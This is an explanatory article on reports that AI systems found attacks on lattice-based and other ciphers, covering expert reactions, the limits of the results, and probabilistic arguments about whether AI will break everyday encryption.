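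Researchers at Cloudflare, which had already deployed ML-KEM widely, reached a similar conclusion on 1 December. According to Thoughtworks' summary of their analysis, the attack would be far slower than existing attacks at today's key sizes and would need more resources than the galaxy contains. Ryan advised organisations that already use ML-KEM, ML-DSA or FN-DSA to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

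Mert Mumtaz, who runs the cryptocurrency infrastructure company Helius, called the work a "nothingburger" both before and after the papers came out, The Block reports. He was right that nobody's data was at risk, but he overlooked the change in what experts believe about structured lattices. Nadim Kobeissi, who had read a draft, thought the research was very significant, though he expected no effect on major cryptocurrencies. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) takes much the same view.

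Other critics objected to how Anthropic handled the release. Kobeissi asked why the company had let fear spread and left it to people like him to reassure the public. According to ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne criticised the company for allowing speculation to build. Some of that speculation was about RSA, which is not the subject of the papers.

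CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer operations than this attack needs. It advises users to choose the highest security level their systems can support, which for ML-KEM means the highest rank, and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. It also wants standards bodies to approve more alternatives, even less efficient ones. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made a similar appeal for homomorphic encryption and related tools, which depend heavily on structured lattices. Blockchains that only need signatures have an easier alternative, since they can use hash-based schemes.

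CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will make real keys easier to break. There are precedents for both outcomes. After the 2013 breakthrough in discrete logarithms for small-characteristic fields, the record size grew tenfold within about a year. The quantum algorithms for ideal lattices, by contrast, had not threatened any standard nine years after the work of Cramer, Ducas and Wesolowski. Reports from the first days of December mention neither an error in Anthropic's proof nor a faster version of the algorithm.

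## How far do the published successes support a forecast?

Some people argue that AI systems that can prove famous theorems will soon break everyday ciphers. In *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm*, published in March, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), guessed that a polynomial-time factoring program was "just a few models away" and expected factoring to be solved within "a decade or two". In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, published in September, Pimpale (2026) argued more cautiously that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions, which AI might overturn.

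Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems now find new mathematics.
2. Finding attacks on ciphers is the same kind of work.
3. The problems behind today's ciphers have serious weaknesses that nobody has found.
4. Finding and using those weaknesses takes an affordable amount of effort.

If all four are true, AI will probably find practical breaks. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first has a probability of 95% and the others have probabilities of 80%, 30% and 40%, each conditional on the earlier ones being true. The probability that all four are true is then about 9%. Raising the first to 100% adds only half a percentage point, while raising the 30% to 60% doubles the result. One more proof of a famous theorem should therefore change a forecast much less than new evidence about undiscovered weaknesses.

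### New mathematics and new attacks

There is little doubt that AI finds new mathematics, but it is less clear how much it depends on people to choose the direction. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says the final step is often easier than finding the right direction "because you know where you want to go". He counts three or four earlier attacks on HAWK that came very close, and Daniël van Gent believes only one modest step was missing.

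The university adds that a person reached similar results later that week, but does not say whether that person had already seen Claude's attack. If the person had not seen it, Claude was ahead by weeks rather than years. An attack found a few weeks early can still do damage, but this example mainly suggests that AI will speed up breaks that people were already close to. There is no sign that people are close to such a break in factoring, since its exponent has not changed since about 1990.

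Some specialists doubted that AI would be any use against lattices. In *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, Doge Protocol (2023) asked NIST's post-quantum forum whether AI could learn to break cryptographic schemes. When the discussion resumed in 2025, Daniel Apon replied that learning algorithms would not "appreciably solve" LWE. He compared it with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of places. Some arrangements of places make this extremely hard, but a good route between London's pubs is easy to find because they weren't placed to make the problem difficult. Cryptographers deliberately choose hard cases, and for LWE they also have a theorem that anyone who can solve random cases can solve the worst cases of certain lattice problems.

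Sophie Schmieg of Google gave a geometric reason to doubt that neural networks can solve learning with errors (LWE). Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which relies on ordinary distance. LWE is closely related to p-adic arithmetic, in which two numbers are close if a high power of a prime p divides their difference. For p = 2, the numbers 1 and 1,025 are close because they differ by 2^10, while 1 and 2 are far apart. Schmieg does not rule out a hidden connection that would let a network use ordinary distance to solve problems about p-adic distance, but she would find one extremely surprising.

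Both arguments concern networks trained on samples, as in the SALSA experiments, but Doge Protocol had asked about AI that designs the attack algorithm, "not ML". The theorem that Apon relies on also doesn't prove that the worst cases are hard. The HAWK attack and the quantum algorithm for module lattices are now direct evidence that the skills carry over to at least some lattice problems.

### Are there serious weaknesses left to find?

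benwr (2026), in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*, points out that nobody has proved that the problems behind cryptography are hard. Someone could in principle publish a fast algorithm tomorrow. The missing proof doesn't make such an algorithm likely, though, because it is equally missing if the problems really are hard.

In July 2026 Matthew Green saw much more room for AI to make progress against public-key schemes than against symmetric ciphers. Bas Westerbaan of Cloudflare had already given the best counterargument on the NIST forum in 2023. He accepted that cryptographers had misjudged problems before, but said that a much faster method might not exist, in which case "even future AI won't make a difference". Another of his arguments has not held up well. He noted that on ordinary hardware the traditional chess program Stockfish easily beat DeepMind's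 AlphaZero, but two years later another participant pointed out that Stockfish now used a neural network too.

A crude calculation shows how much Westerbaan's point matters. If we are looking at a record that has stood for T years at a random moment in its lifetime, the chance that it falls in the next t years is t / (T + t). The exponent for factoring has stood for about 36 years, so its chance of falling within ten years is 10/46, or 22%. If AI did ten years' worth of human research every year, the chance would be 100/136, or 74%. For a problem studied for only four years, the chance is 71% even without AI. But the rule assumes that every record eventually falls. If no better factoring algorithm exists, the correct figure is 0% however fast the research goes. A lower exponent might also be no use for factoring 2,048-bit numbers.

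Hotz supports his forecast by noting that mathematicians did not prove until 2002 that a computer can test in polynomial time whether a number is prime. However, people had been using fast primality tests since the 1970s, so the proof did not make an impossible calculation possible. Nobody has even an unproven polynomial-time method for factoring on ordinary computers.

### Failed attempts and withheld successes

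The HAWK and AES attacks cost about $100,000 each, which suggests that searching for weaknesses is affordable. But AI companies choose what to publish, and Anthropic gave no total for the schemes it had tried. If only one attempt in 20 succeeds, each success costs about $2 million once the failures are included. Many governments could still afford that, so unpublished failures create more doubt about how often AI will succeed than about whether it can. The published results for the Erdős run in FrontierMath and the harder tasks in CryptanalysisBench include failures, and in both, models failed far more often than they succeeded.

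If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/n. Twenty failures suggest a rate below 15%, because at that rate the chance of 20 failures in a row is only about 4%. But attempts by copies of the same model may not be independent, since the copies may all miss the same idea or give up too early, as Claude did at first with AES. Next year's model may also be better.

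The published record may also leave out successes. According to a Wall Street Journal article quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged agencies and businesses in early December to upgrade their encryption immediately. The article says the warning followed private disclosures by AI companies of previously unknown weaknesses in current systems, and that government cybersecurity agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" from recent AI advances. The disclosures may have included only the lattice results that Anthropic later published, or others as well. HAWK's designers received the attack weeks before the public did, so some delay in publication is normal.

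*Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the NSA in urging a fast move to post-quantum cryptography. This advice is weak evidence of how likely an AI break is, because organisations already needed to replace RSA and elliptic curves on account of quantum computers. Replacing them takes years, so even a small chance of a sudden break is a good reason to start early.

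### What slows down checking

Anyone can test a claimed attack, without understanding the method, by generating a random key and checking whether the program recovers it. A false claim would have almost no chance of passing, since a random guess at a 128-bit key has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right.

Nobody can run the seven-round AES attack, so two researchers had to check its parts and its operation count separately, which took them nearly a month. Green warns that models are better at producing results that merely look real than at producing real ones.

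Formal proofs help with part of this. Aaronson says that the Lean versions of recent AI proofs establish correctness well beyond what a mathematics journal normally requires. But a theorem about an attack also has to account for all the computation the attack needs. Suppose an attacker knows one message and its ciphertext, and has a table listing what that message encrypts to under every possible AES-128 key. A single lookup then narrows the key down to a few candidates at most. A formal proof of that would be valid, but building the table would take 2^128 encryptions. People still have to notice if the theorem leaves out that work, and judge whether the result is new and whether its unproven assumptions are plausible.

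Anthropic predicts that cryptographers will soon have more AI results than they can check, as software maintainers already do with bug reports. Ryan expected it to take weeks or months to work out what the lattice result means for the standards. Members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the field's main professional body, have been debating the association's future under the title "IACR in the Age of AI". One applied cryptographer who replied to Green expects conferences to receive so many competent AI-written papers that there will be too few people to review them.

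This backlog offers little protection against the most dangerous discoveries. Criminals with a fast factoring program could confirm that it works by multiplying the factors it finds, without waiting for reviewers. Checking is more likely to delay research that builds on a series of partial results, because one undetected mistake can invalidate all the later work.

### What experts and laboratories expect

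In 2023 Mike Ounsworth of the security company Entrust predicted on the NIST forum that AI would speed up the discovery of better factoring and lattice-reduction algorithms. He also thought that these algorithms would have to obey the limits in existing security proofs. But most such proofs show only that a scheme is as hard to break as some underlying problem, and they set no limit on how fast someone might solve that problem.

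By 2026 most experts took the possibility seriously but disagreed about how much had changed. On 28 July Schneier called Anthropic's findings "still early results" but worth watching. Green said he saw no evidence of a ceiling on what models could do, though he also said they suddenly go from helpful to clueless in advanced research.

On 30 November Aaronson wrote that, if Anthropic's proof was correct, researchers could no longer consider Ring-LWE and Module-LWE hard for quantum computers. He expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, and stressed that large constants "very often are improved". Anthropic was more restrained. The Block quotes it as calling the result "a limited signal" of possible future weaknesses and describing ML-KEM and ML-DSA as "two of the strongest public key algorithms available".

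Daniele Micciancio, a member of CIRG, sees AI as speeding up a familiar cycle of attack and repair. He told Metz that it will ultimately help people design better cryptography. As an example of AI helping defenders, Metz cites a Google team that used it to prove that the protocol behind the messaging app Signal is secure. But such a proof typically assumes that the primitives inside the protocol are secure. Repair also takes time, and it can't protect encrypted messages that an attacker has already recorded.

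Few of these people give numbers. Hotz names a period but no probability, and he hopes that secure public-key cryptography will turn out to be impossible. Aaronson gives probabilities for P ≠ NP, a different question, but they show how someone can update a forecast. He changed his probability by no more than two percentage points after each of two results that astonished experts. After the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, he lowered it from 97% to 95%, which reduced the odds from 32:1 to 19:1. He was in effect treating that result as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. After the proof of VP ≠ VNP, he raised it to 96%, or 24:1, a factor of about 1.3 in the other direction.

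### Evidence that should change a forecast

An observation should raise confidence that AI will break a cipher only if that observation is more likely when a break is coming than when one isn't. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a scheme has a practical weakness, and a model audits the scheme and finds nothing. If the audit had a 10% chance of catching such a weakness, the chance that one exists falls to 28%, but if it had a 90% chance, the figure falls to 4%. Laboratories could estimate this detection rate by hiding known kinds of weakness in unfamiliar schemes, although a new kind might be harder to find.

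| Observation | Effect on confidence in an AI break | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new method factors faster than the number field sieve, and its lead grows with key length | Large increase | People have tuned the sieve for over 30 years |
| Someone brings the new lattice attack close to the speed of sieving at real key sizes | Large increase | It would turn a theoretical advantage into a practical one |
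| The lattice attack gets somewhat faster but stays far above 2^1000 operations | Very small increase | CIRG already expects improvements |
| AI proves another famous theorem | Small increase | Few people still doubt that AI can find new mathematics |
| Models that reliably find hidden weaknesses fail on RSA, AES and ML-KEM after long, documented attempts | Decrease | They would probably have found a weakness within their reach |

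Forecasts are easier to judge when the tests are chosen in advance. In February 2025 Doge Protocol proposed two signs that AI had transformed cryptography. The first was that NIST would standardise an AI-designed scheme. The second was that AI would break a scheme that NIST had standardised or was considering in a final round. Seventeen months later, the attack on HAWK came close to meeting the second test, though it weakened the scheme rather than breaking it at full size.

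America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) uses a similar scale for claims about RSA, from "low" for rumours to "confirmed" for repeatable breaks of real-size keys. On 29 November it rated the evidence as low. The scale counts a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key as "credible". However, one factored key is weak evidence of a new algorithm, since Lu and Weis set their records with the old sieve. A convincing demonstration would also include running times at several key lengths, to show how quickly the work grows as keys get longer.
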